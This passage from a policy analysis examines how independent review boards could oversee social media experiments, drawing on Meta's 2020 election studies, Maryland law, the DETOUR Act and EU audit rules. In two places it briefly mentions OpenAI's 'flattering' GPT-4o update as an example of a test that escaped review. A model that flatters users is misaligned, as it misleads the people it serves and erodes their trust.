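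A board would also learn little about slow effects from a two-week test. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with weaker penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues think such reversals are rare. At Netflix, for instance, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But these comparisons cover business measures, not whether people become lonelier or more dependent. A board could ask the company to keep a small group on the old version for a year after a launch. At least seven platforms already run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

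If the board also covered launches, including those without a prior test, the extra work might be modest because many launches follow tests the board already knows about.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* reports on a leaked list of nearly 1,200 Google experiments, more than 800 of them active in June 2025. Competitors would want to see such a list, and so would website owners trying to improve their search rankings. Commercial boards are used to keeping secrets, but a file of everything a platform is testing would be worth more to a thief than most drug protocols. A company might agree to show the board its plans only on the company's own computers, which would protect the secrets but also let the company control what the board saw.

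### The 2020 election studies at Meta

The best evidence on what outsiders can see comes from a project in which a platform agreed to be unusually open. In August 2020, Facebook (2020), now Meta, announced that 17 outside academics would work with its own researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people during that year's US election. Professors Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academics and chose the other 15. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics.

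About 309,000 users agreed to take part in the 2020 election experiments, knowing that their feeds might change. Some stopped using the platforms for a while, and others had political ads removed or saw posts in chronological order. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys, and its IRB approved the experiments. NORC's *2020 Election Research Project* page lists Facebook as the client, so the board belonged to an organization that the company under review was paying.

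Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* that Meta's staff wrote the code that turned raw platform data into tables, and the academics reviewed and approved it. The academics inspected results through screen sharing and, when possible, repeated analyses on data stripped of identifying details. They had the final say over the papers, and Meta could request changes only to protect confidential or personal information.

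The precautions were better than those for Facebook's 2010 voting experiment. The researchers estimated in advance that an experiment could shift a candidate's total by at most 49 votes in the largest state. Walsh found that the 2010 study lacked this kind of calculation.

Even so, Meta treated the number of minutes people spent on its platforms as sensitive business information, so Allcott and colleagues could report use only relative to the average. A board would need the actual minutes to judge a test meant to keep people on an app for longer.

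Meta also invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the 2020 US election research partnership and report on it. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings, interviewed 41 people, and had access to emails and drafts. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he thought the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but did not consider the project a model for others because it had "independence by permission".

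He meant that the academics were free only within limits that Meta controlled. The company funded the project, held the raw data, could refuse requests on legal or privacy grounds, and would not let the academics invent new features to test. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, but a company can probably describe most requests for new engineering as logistical problems.

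Meta's staff also influenced the order of the work by recommending finishing the experiments first. They had told Wagner that the papers on the experiments were the least likely to find large effects. Wagner pointed out that the experiments were also the quickest to analyze, so the advice may have been innocent.

Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. On one paper, the academics asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta did not provide it. After the journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academics could have used network data. One of them replied that Meta had said no, and the Meta researcher explained that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

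According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Wagner and several of the researchers said that Meta provided virtually all the data they requested and did not try to influence the work. The former employees' account could still be true, because people can request only data they know exists. A hired board would also have trouble knowing what to request, and it would have much less time to find out.

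### The dispute over the comparison group

One of the studies, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton, compared Facebook's usual algorithm with a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020. It found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower with the algorithm, which seemed to reflect well on Meta.

But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to the News Feed around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. These changes altered the feed of the comparison group, the users who kept the algorithm, partway through the experiment. Using other data from Meta, they estimated that the share of news views from untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% while the measures were in force. They acknowledged that their definition of untrustworthy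 sources differed from the experiment's and that the two periods did not match exactly, so the figure can't simply be subtracted from the original result.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on the emergency measures in October 2020, and Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* mentioned them in its coverage of the first papers. But the public still doesn't know exactly when most of them began and ended. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write, which covers 12 of the 63 measures. One measure made posts with certain voter-fraud keywords less visible. Meta ended it on November 30 and brought it back after the January 6 attack on the Capitol, so the comparison group's feed probably changed more than once during the experiment.

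Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers. The researchers stood by their conclusions, replying that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time and that their paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner told *Science* editor-in-chief Holden Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

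Thorp thought no correction was warranted, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. *Science* instead published an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), to draw attention to the concerns.

All of these accounts could be true. Meta may have answered every question without anyone considering how the emergency measures would affect the comparison. A review board following its rules would not necessarily have caught the problem either. A researcher must get approval to change a study, but Meta had changed the product for everyone, and few people would consider that an amendment to one experiment.

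The issue arose again in July 2026, when *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reported another experiment from the project. It found that removing posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation did not change people's attitudes. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, called the study good science in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), but noted that the emergency measures had already reduced such posts in everyone's feeds.

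These results appeared almost six years after the election. By then Meta had ended the U.S. third-party fact-checking that the experiment relied on. Munger criticizes the whole project in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, partly because platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such studies. A board deciding whether to let a test continue would need to hear about other changes to the platform within days.

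In other respects a board needs less access than the academics did. It does not have to measure political polarization, so it can judge most plans without seeing individual users' data. But it needs to know what else the company is changing, what the test is doing to people, and which tests the board has not seen.

### Giving the board a better view

A complete log would help most. It should list every test, launch and emergency change, with the dates, the number of users affected, what changed for them and who cleared it. Meta evidently kept a record of its 63 measures, since Jackson's memo says the congressional committee had received the full list with dates.

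A log of experiments would take fairly little work to keep if software compiled it. In the system that Lees and Martin Montull describe, a line of code checks whether a numbered experiment applies to each request and then shows the new version or the old one. If no test can run without a number, the same system can log each test before it starts, and an engineer would find it hard to leave one out. The board would still depend on the engineer's description of what the test does.

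Random checks would address that weakness and the problem of wrongly cleared tests. Suppose the board picks 200 of the 9,500 tests cleared each year and spends three hours on each. That adds 600 hours and brings the total to 2,800, still less than two full-time jobs. If 95 of the cleared tests should have had a review, the sample would contain two of them on average and have an 87% chance of containing at least one. The board would still miss most of the 95, but it would learn which rules were failing, and engineers would know that someone might check their descriptions.

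The board could also set triggers that automatically send a test to its reviewers. These should rely on facts that software can check, because an engineer can describe a test's purpose in many ways. A test might need review if it includes users under 18, uses predictions about people's mood or health, or lets an algorithm adjust itself. Results could also be triggers, such as a sharp rise in late-night use among the heaviest users. The board would have to choose the triggers carefully, because sending the panel 1,000 tests instead of 100 would require 2,000 hours from each of its five members, which is more than a full-time job.

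Finally, the board needs the power to stop a running test. The election studies had a stopping rule, which Allcott and colleagues say was inspired by clinical trials. The researchers would have returned users to the normal feed if an experiment had lowered voter registration or intention to vote by significantly more than five percentage points, or raised exposure to untrustworthy or false content by significantly more than ten. They checked on October 26, about a month after the chronological feed experiment began, and found effects far below these limits.

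Stopping a test is technically easy. Meta's engineers already have what their slides call a "Big Red Button" for advertising experiments, so the board would need a contract that obliges the company to stop a test when the board asks.

A board that could stop tests would still find it hard to know when to do so. A limit of five percentage points would miss effects as small as those in the emotional contagion study, which were at most about a tenth of a point. But a very sensitive limit would stop many harmless tests. Suppose the board tracked one measure of distress in 10,000 tests a year that had no effect on it, and stopped every test with a statistically significant increase at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a significant change in about 500 tests, and half of those changes would be increases, so the board would stop about 250 tests a year by mistake. If it used the sensitive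 limit only for the 500 tests that its reviewers had read, it would stop about a dozen by mistake, and the company could run those again.

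## Who could hold the board and the company to account

A platform that wanted strict review could agree by contract to send the board every test of certain sensitive kinds, stop any test the board refused and pay several years' fees in advance. If the company then ran a refused test, the board could sue, but it would probably struggle to find other clients after taking one to court. Users would have no contract to sue under, since a contract generally binds only the parties that signed it. They would also be unlikely to hear about the refused test, because the board would normally have promised to keep the company's plans confidential.

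In most of the United States, no law requires a company to sign a contract with a review board, send it a particular test or publish the board's decisions. If the company ignored the board's refusal to approve a test, the worst consequence would be losing the board's services.

The law against deceptive business practices would help a little. If a company announced that it never experiments on users' moods without an outside board's approval, and then ran such an experiment without approval, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception, much as it did when TRUSTe broke its promise of yearly recertification. The wording of the announcement matters, because a company that says only that it "works with an outside ethics board" has promised almost nothing.

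The FTC has also ordered Facebook to submit its privacy practices, though not its experiments, to outside review. Schroeder describes a settlement that took effect in 2012, under which an independent professional had to audit the company's privacy program every two years for twenty years. Facebook hired the auditor. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order, and the new terms let the FTC approve or remove the auditor. No US regulator has that power over a platform's choice of ethics board.

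### Maryland's law

Maryland law goes further than federal law. According to the state's attorney general, a law that took effect in October 2002 applies the federal rules on research ethics to all research in Maryland, whoever pays for it. IRBs must show their minutes to anyone who asks, after removing confidential material. The attorney general can also go to court to stop unlawful research.

According to the Maryland Attorney General's letter to the governor (2002), the state law applies the federal rules to research regardless of funding but keeps the federal exemptions for certain low-risk studies. It also extends the special rules on children to all research, so a company studying teenagers in Maryland would have to follow them even if it took no federal money. The Attorney General adds that institutions need a reasonable process for deciding which studies are exempt, and cites federal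 advice that researchers should not decide this for their own studies. At many platforms, the engineer who wants to run a test may also classify it.

In 2014 James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, two law professors at the University of Maryland, tried to use Maryland's law on human subjects research against Facebook and OkCupid. They argued that the companies' experiments were research on human subjects because the companies had changed what people saw in order to study their reactions. Maryland law requires informed consent and an IRB's approval for all such research, and the companies had obtained neither. Facebook had chosen its participants from people who used the site in English, so they almost certainly included Marylanders, probably thousands.

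The professors had already written to the journal that published the Facebook study, to the FTC and to the federal research ethics office. Their letter to the ethics office was about Cornell, whose IRB had decided that no review was necessary. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) uses the term "IRB laundering" for this kind of arrangement, in which an institution that has to follow the rules avoids review by handing enough of the work to one that doesn't. He considers stopping it the most urgent task.

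The professors also asked both companies for their boards' minutes, which Maryland law makes available on request. Facebook refused and OkCupid did not reply. Grimmelmann wrote that the companies' responses amounted to admitting that they had no IRBs, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*. The professors then sent a ten-page letter to Douglas Gansler, the state's attorney general. MediaPost reported that they wanted a court order barring the companies from further experiments on users without informed consent. Read literally, such an order would have been stricter than the Common Rule, which lets a board waive consent for some minimal-risk studies.

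Facebook replied that neither the Common Rule nor the Maryland law was designed for research conducted in these circumstances. Its lawyer repeatedly called the experiment "research", which Grimmelmann took as a concession. Schroeder reads the Maryland law as excluding product testing, and thought the company's best defense would be to argue that the experiment fell into that category.

The technology blog Techdirt made the fullest case for Facebook in *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board*. Maryland's statute, whose text appears in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements*, uses the federal definition of research, which covers only work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Techdirt argued that Facebook wanted to improve its product and published the results as an extra. It said Grimmelmann's reading would require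 a review board for a blog that tried out two headlines, a film studio that surveyed an audience or a company that ran a cola taste test.

These examples are weaker than they look. The Common Rule exempts most taste tests and many surveys, and Maryland kept those exemptions. Headline tests produce little generalizable knowledge, but the Facebook study was designed to produce it, so Grimmelmann and Henry were probably right about that study. Their case against OkCupid was harder to make, because OkCupid could more plausibly say it was checking its own matching formula.

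Gansler said in September 2014 that his office would review the complaint and wanted to meet the companies. He noted that they had already stopped the experiments. He left office in January 2015, and the office had apparently taken no formal action by the time Schroeder wrote in 2016. So no court seems to have decided whether the law covers a platform's experiments.

The law's enforcement clause may help explain this. According to Justia's *Maryland Health*, the attorney general may seek an injunction or other relief "to prevent" unlawful research, but Facebook's experiment had ended more than two years before the complaint. The attorney general also cannot duplicate a federal agency's enforcement, or sue if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is not warranted. If federal officials had looked into the study and dropped the matter, Facebook could have argued that Maryland had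 to drop it too.

A commercial board would fit easily into Maryland's system. WCG and Advarra already apply the federal rules, and a company that ran a study without the required approval would be breaking the law, not just a contract. But the law doesn't specify who chooses or pays the board, and it covers only experiments that count as research. OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o update would probably have needed no approval in Maryland either, because it was run to inform a launch decision.

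### The White House draft of 2015

The Obama administration proposed a different role for review boards in its draft Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act of February 2015. The draft would have required companies that used personal data in ways their customers would not expect to give those customers extra notice and control. A company could avoid this duty if a Privacy Review Board approved by the FTC supervised the work. The board had to find that notice was impractical, that the benefits would not go only to the company, that the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce privacy risks, and that the likely benefits outweighed the remaining risks.

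*There Oughta Be a Law* notes that these criteria resemble the Common Rule's conditions for waiving consent. One difference favors users, because a company could not justify a project by its own profit alone. A commercial board could presumably have applied for the FTC's approval, and the company would have had a reason to use the board, since approval would have excused the company from a legal duty. Voluntary review lacks that incentive.

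However, the draft, which Congress did not pass, was about privacy. A company that tested a gloomier news feed without using anyone's data in an unexpected way might never have needed the board.

### A commercial board under the DETOUR Act

The Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act* (2023) comes closest of any US bill to requiring review boards for platforms. It would apply to online services with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period.

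The bill tells the company to "establish" an independent review board, but an existing board hired for the job could qualify, because the bill defines such a board as a group that the company has "formally designated" to review its research. The company would choose the board, and the FTC would have no say in the choice unless the agency's later rules gave it one.

The definition also requires the board to do more than review studies. It must protect users' autonomy and privacy, prevent manipulative practices, promote transparent interface design, continually evaluate industry practices, and issue guidance. Commercial IRBs don't do most of this today. To meet the definition, one would have to set up a separate panel with broader responsibilities and hire people who understand product design.

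**Registration and disclosure.** The company would have to make sure that the board registered with the FTC. The registration would include:

- every member's name and resume
- how the board reports to the company's management
- how the board learns of new research and can veto or change it
- what the members are paid
- any conflict of interest a member might have

The last two items concern individuals, so a commercial board's members might have no conflicts to report even if the firm that employs them had earned millions of dollars consulting for the platform. The bill does not require disclosure of the fees the platform pays the firm, the firm's other contracts with the platform or the names of the firm's owners, and it does not require the FTC to publish the registrations. The connections between WCG and Novo Nordisk's parent would not have to appear on such a form, because they are between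 companies.

The board could approve covered research, require changes or refuse it, and would review approved research periodically. The bill does not separately prohibit a company from proceeding after a refusal, but doing so would presumably be a breach, which the FTC could treat like a violation of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. FTC enforcement would be a large improvement on a contract that only the board could enforce.

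The bill would also require the board to write guidance and rules for the company's user interfaces. This part of the bill reaches furthest beyond experiments, since the rules would apply to products the company launches without testing. But a commercial board would have an awkward double role, selling the platform a second service and then judging experiments on designs that might follow its own rules.

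The company would need each user's express consent before dividing users into groups for covered research. Agreeing to the terms of service would not count as consent. Users under 17 could not give valid consent, so the company could not include them. Unlike an IRB under the Common Rule, the board could not waive the consent requirement. If the company discovered that it lacked valid consent from some users, it would have two business days to get it. After that, it would have to delete their data, or stop the research if deletion was impossible.

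**Independence.** The FTC would have two years to write rules for the boards, including standards to protect them from "improper or undue influence" by the company. The bill does not specify those standards. The FTC might bar a board from selling other services to the company, or require a contract that the company could not end after the board rejected an experiment. Or it might simply accept a signed statement that the board was independent.

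As written, the bill would probably let a commercial board qualify if it took on the extra duties. The bill does not forbid clients from paying the board, so the FTC would have to decide in a rulemaking how much of that conflict of interest to tolerate. Bioethicists have argued about this question since at least 2000, and commercial boards and platforms would both lobby the agency.

### Which experiments the bill would cover

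The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2019) covered any study of users' observable actions, or of mental states that the company inferred from their behavior. The 2021 version was almost as broad, but the sponsors narrowed the 2023 version to research in which the experimenter sets out to "alter or manipulate the emotions of users".

The table shows how the two definitions would probably apply to some of the experiments in earlier sections, assuming the company was large enough.

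| Experiment | 2019 bill | 2023 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Two headlines for one story | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Facebook's emotional contagion study | Covered | Covered |
| Facebook's 2010 voting message | Covered | Probably not, since it aimed at turnout |
| Feed ranking changed to increase time spent | Covered | Probably not |
| OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update | Covered | Probably not, since the company did not set out to change moods |
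| A warmer chatbot personality | Covered | Arguable |

Neither version of the bill covers the right set of experiments. The 2019 bill would have required every user's informed consent even for a headline test, which would have ended ordinary A/B testing at the largest companies. The 2023 bill leaves out most of the experiments that worry critics. Its definition depends on the experimenter's intent, so a company could describe a test of a more upsetting feed as a test of how long people stay.

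A better definition would cover a test's likely effects as well as its purpose. The bill already takes this approach elsewhere by banning interfaces with the "purpose or substantial effect" of impairing users' choices about consent or data. If covered research included tests likely to alter users' emotions substantially, the board could have asked to see OpenAI's test. The company would still be the first to judge what was likely, but the FTC could at least challenge a plainly unreasonable judgment.

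### The case against the bill

The American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* criticized the 2019 version for vagueness. The bill did not define "authenticated user", so it was unclear whether the threshold counted people outside the United States or visitors without an account. Depending on the answer, the bill might have covered three Facebook services or dozens of large sites. The 2023 bill still does not define the term. The think tank also thought the 2019 bill's ban on impairing users' choices would let the FTC second-guess every design decision.

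Its other main objection was that companies would have to report minor changes to their algorithms, and that spammers would use the reports to get around the filters. This overstates the 2019 bill, which required disclosure only for experiments meant to increase engagement or "product conversion", meaning sales or sign-ups. A spam filter test would rarely be one. The consent rule would have been a bigger problem, because a company can't get informed consent to test a spam filter without telling people, some of them spammers, that it is testing one.

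The 2019 bill also had a weakness that would have favored the industry. It would have let an association of large platforms register with the FTC as a standards body and write rules for its members. The association needed only one director who represented users and took no money from the platforms. The FTC could not have acted against a company that relied in good faith on the association's guidance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that such arrangements were rare but had precedents. The 2023 version dropped the association and had the FTC write the definitions, with help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

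A more basic objection to any law of this kind is that it could restrain speech. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. A platform could argue that having to get permission before changing its feed is a prior restraint, which US courts rarely allow. The government would reply that it was regulating experiments on people, not the content of posts. It is hard to predict who would win, but the platform's argument would be strongest against a board that could refuse a ranking change because of its political effects, one of the powers the voting experiment seemed to call for.

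In 2019 Davis Wright Tremaine saw no reason to expect the bill to pass soon, and it has not passed. The 2023 version lapsed when that Congress ended, and AGORA's *DETOUR Act* lists it as defunct. Its sponsors came from both parties and included John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader since January 2025, but nobody appears to have introduced a new version. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Fischer Lead Bipartisan Reintroduction of Legislation to Ban Manipulative 'Dark Patterns'* (2023), focused mostly on interfaces that trick people into giving up personal data. Review boards were a secondary part of the bill, and a future version could easily leave them out.

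### Disclosure laws and limits on research with minors

In 2024 Minnesota passed the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which requires social media platforms to publish information about product experiments on 1,000 or more users. Disclosure is cheaper than prior review because it needs no board, and the requirement applies whether or not the company considers a test research. Readers could also use the published information to check whether a board hired by the company had missed something.

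Disclosure comes too late to protect the people in the experiment. A platform that runs 10,000 tests a year could also hide the few worrying ones among thousands of tests of button colors. If a board published its decisions, outsiders could see which tests it had thought needed closer review. Platforms may also challenge disclosure laws in court, as they have challenged several other state laws on social media.

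Congress has recently given more attention to children than to experiments in general. In mid-2026 the House passed a bill on children's online privacy and safety, but key senators opposed it as too easy on large technology companies, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*. Before the vote, Senator Richard Blumenthal called the House's revised Kids Online Safety Act "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

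Some drafts of children's legislation have gone further and would ban market and product research on children under 13 and require a parent's permission for research on teenagers. A ban is simpler to enforce than a board's judgment about whether a test is minimal risk for a 15-year-old. But because it covers only tests, it would not stop a company from launching a feature to teenagers untested.

### Outside audits in the European Union

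The EU has accepted client payment for outside reviewers of platforms and tried to limit the damage. Its Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, these companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company picks the auditor, subject to three main restrictions:

- The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must not sell them in the 12 months after it.
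- The same auditor may not audit the company for more than ten years in a row.
- The auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

Federal rules on US review boards contain none of these. The restriction on other services would matter to WCG and Advarra, which both sell more than ethics review. The rule on fees might affect them too, because in drug trials they earn later fees only if they approve the study. A platform's board could avoid having its fees depend on approval by charging one price for all its work on a test.

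The EU's rules leave the main pressure on auditors in place, though. An auditor whose fee is fixed this year still wants the company to hire it again next year, and it can keep the work for up to ten years. In Gujarat, where factories also chose and paid their auditors, audits were unreliable even with a three-year limit.

The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, but they do not approve experiments in advance. Those duties include assessing the risks its service poses to minors, elections, and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must do this itself every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Act covers launches, which the Common Rule does not, and harm to people outside any experiment.

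EU law also provides penalties, which a voluntary arrangement lacks. A company that receives a critical audit must explain within a month what it will change or why it won't, and must publish the audit report with confidential parts removed. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the Digital Services Act, and in December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million. Because the Commission can act on an auditor's findings, the auditor doesn't need a veto.

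A similar arrangement could work for US platforms if Congress wanted it. A commercial board might check once a year whether a platform had classified its tests correctly, instead of approving each one. That would avoid the delays and constitutional objections that come with requiring advance permission. But it would not have stopped a test like OpenAI's before users were exposed to it, and the board would discover a two-week experiment long after it ended.

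The EU may soon regulate some of the products themselves. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would restrict manipulative interfaces and addictive design. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but question its scope, its coherence and how effectively it would protect people, in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. If the law passes, a board reviewing a test in Europe could ask whether the design would be legal to launch, which is easier to answer than whether the test is ethical.

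### Boards the company does not control

All the US proposals so far would let the company pick its own reviewer. Several alternatives would not, and each has a cost.

The mildest change would be to replace for-profit boards with nonprofit ones. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist, and Stephen Rosenfeld, the former head of Western IRB, suggested in 2020 that nonprofit boards could be an alternative to those owned by private equity firms. A nonprofit has no investors demanding growth, so its managers would have less reason to set quotas or sell their clients other services. But a nonprofit that depended on fees from a few platforms would also find it hard to refuse them, and TRUSTe's seal was unreliable even while TRUSTe was a nonprofit. Founders would also have to raise money before they had any clients.

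A regulator could instead assign the board. The FTC might keep a list of approved boards and choose one at random for each platform, for a fixed term of perhaps three years. The platform could not choose a lenient reviewer or drop a strict one, so the board would lose nothing by refusing a test. Random assignment was one of the changes that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. In Basel, giving each ethics committee its own territory had a similar effect.

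Having a regulator assign boards to companies has practical drawbacks. The United States has only two large commercial boards, and neither has much experience of platforms, so the list would be short at first. A company assigned a slow or incompetent board would be stuck with it for years unless it could appeal. To maintain the list, the regulator would have to judge the boards' quality, and federal agencies have not found a good way to do that for drug trials. The regulator would also have to resist pressure from companies that wanted a particular board removed.

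Paying boards from a common fund, financed by a levy on each platform, would remove the other half of the problem. The sums would be small. If ten platforms each ran 10,000 tests a year, and each needed the 2,800 hours of review estimated earlier, including random checks, the total at $300 an hour would be $8.4 million a year. If the ten companies had $1 trillion in combined revenue, the levy would take less than one cent of every $1,000. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would take less than nine cents.

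The larger problem is political, because Congress would have to create the levy and companies would fight over how to share it. The EU already charges large platforms a yearly fee to fund its supervision, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged the Commission's method of calculating the fee, and in 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set that method. A levy would also need checks on quality, since a board with a guaranteed income could become lazy even if it had no financial reason to be lenient.

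In some countries, public bodies review research. In Britain, volunteer committees working under a public authority review health research without charging the researchers. Swedish law requires a state agency's approval for research that uses a method intended to affect people physically or psychologically, whoever pays for it, so an academic study like Facebook's would need approval there. But the law defines research as scientific work, so a company testing a change before a launch could probably avoid review.

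A publicly run committee can reject a test without losing a client. But it may be slow, since it has little to gain from answering quickly, and most platform tests last only a few weeks. It would also let officials decide which changes to a news feed a company may try. A government could block a ranking test if it expected to dislike the results. That risk is much smaller with drug trials, and it is a good reason to limit officials to appointing and paying the reviewers, with no say over individual tests.

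WCG and Advarra could keep reviewing studies under such an arrangement, because a regulator could change who chooses and pays them without replacing them. In Gujarat, private businesses did the audits before and after the reform. Commercial boards might prefer assignment to competing for clients, since it would give them steady work without needing a sales department.

Platforms could try part of this without a new law. Several could set up a fund, run by trustees from outside the industry, to assign each company a board and pay the board's fees in advance. Their agreement could require the trustees to publish how many tests each board had reviewed, changed and refused. A company could still leave when its term ended, but it would have to leave publicly, and the other members would have good reason to draw attention to it.
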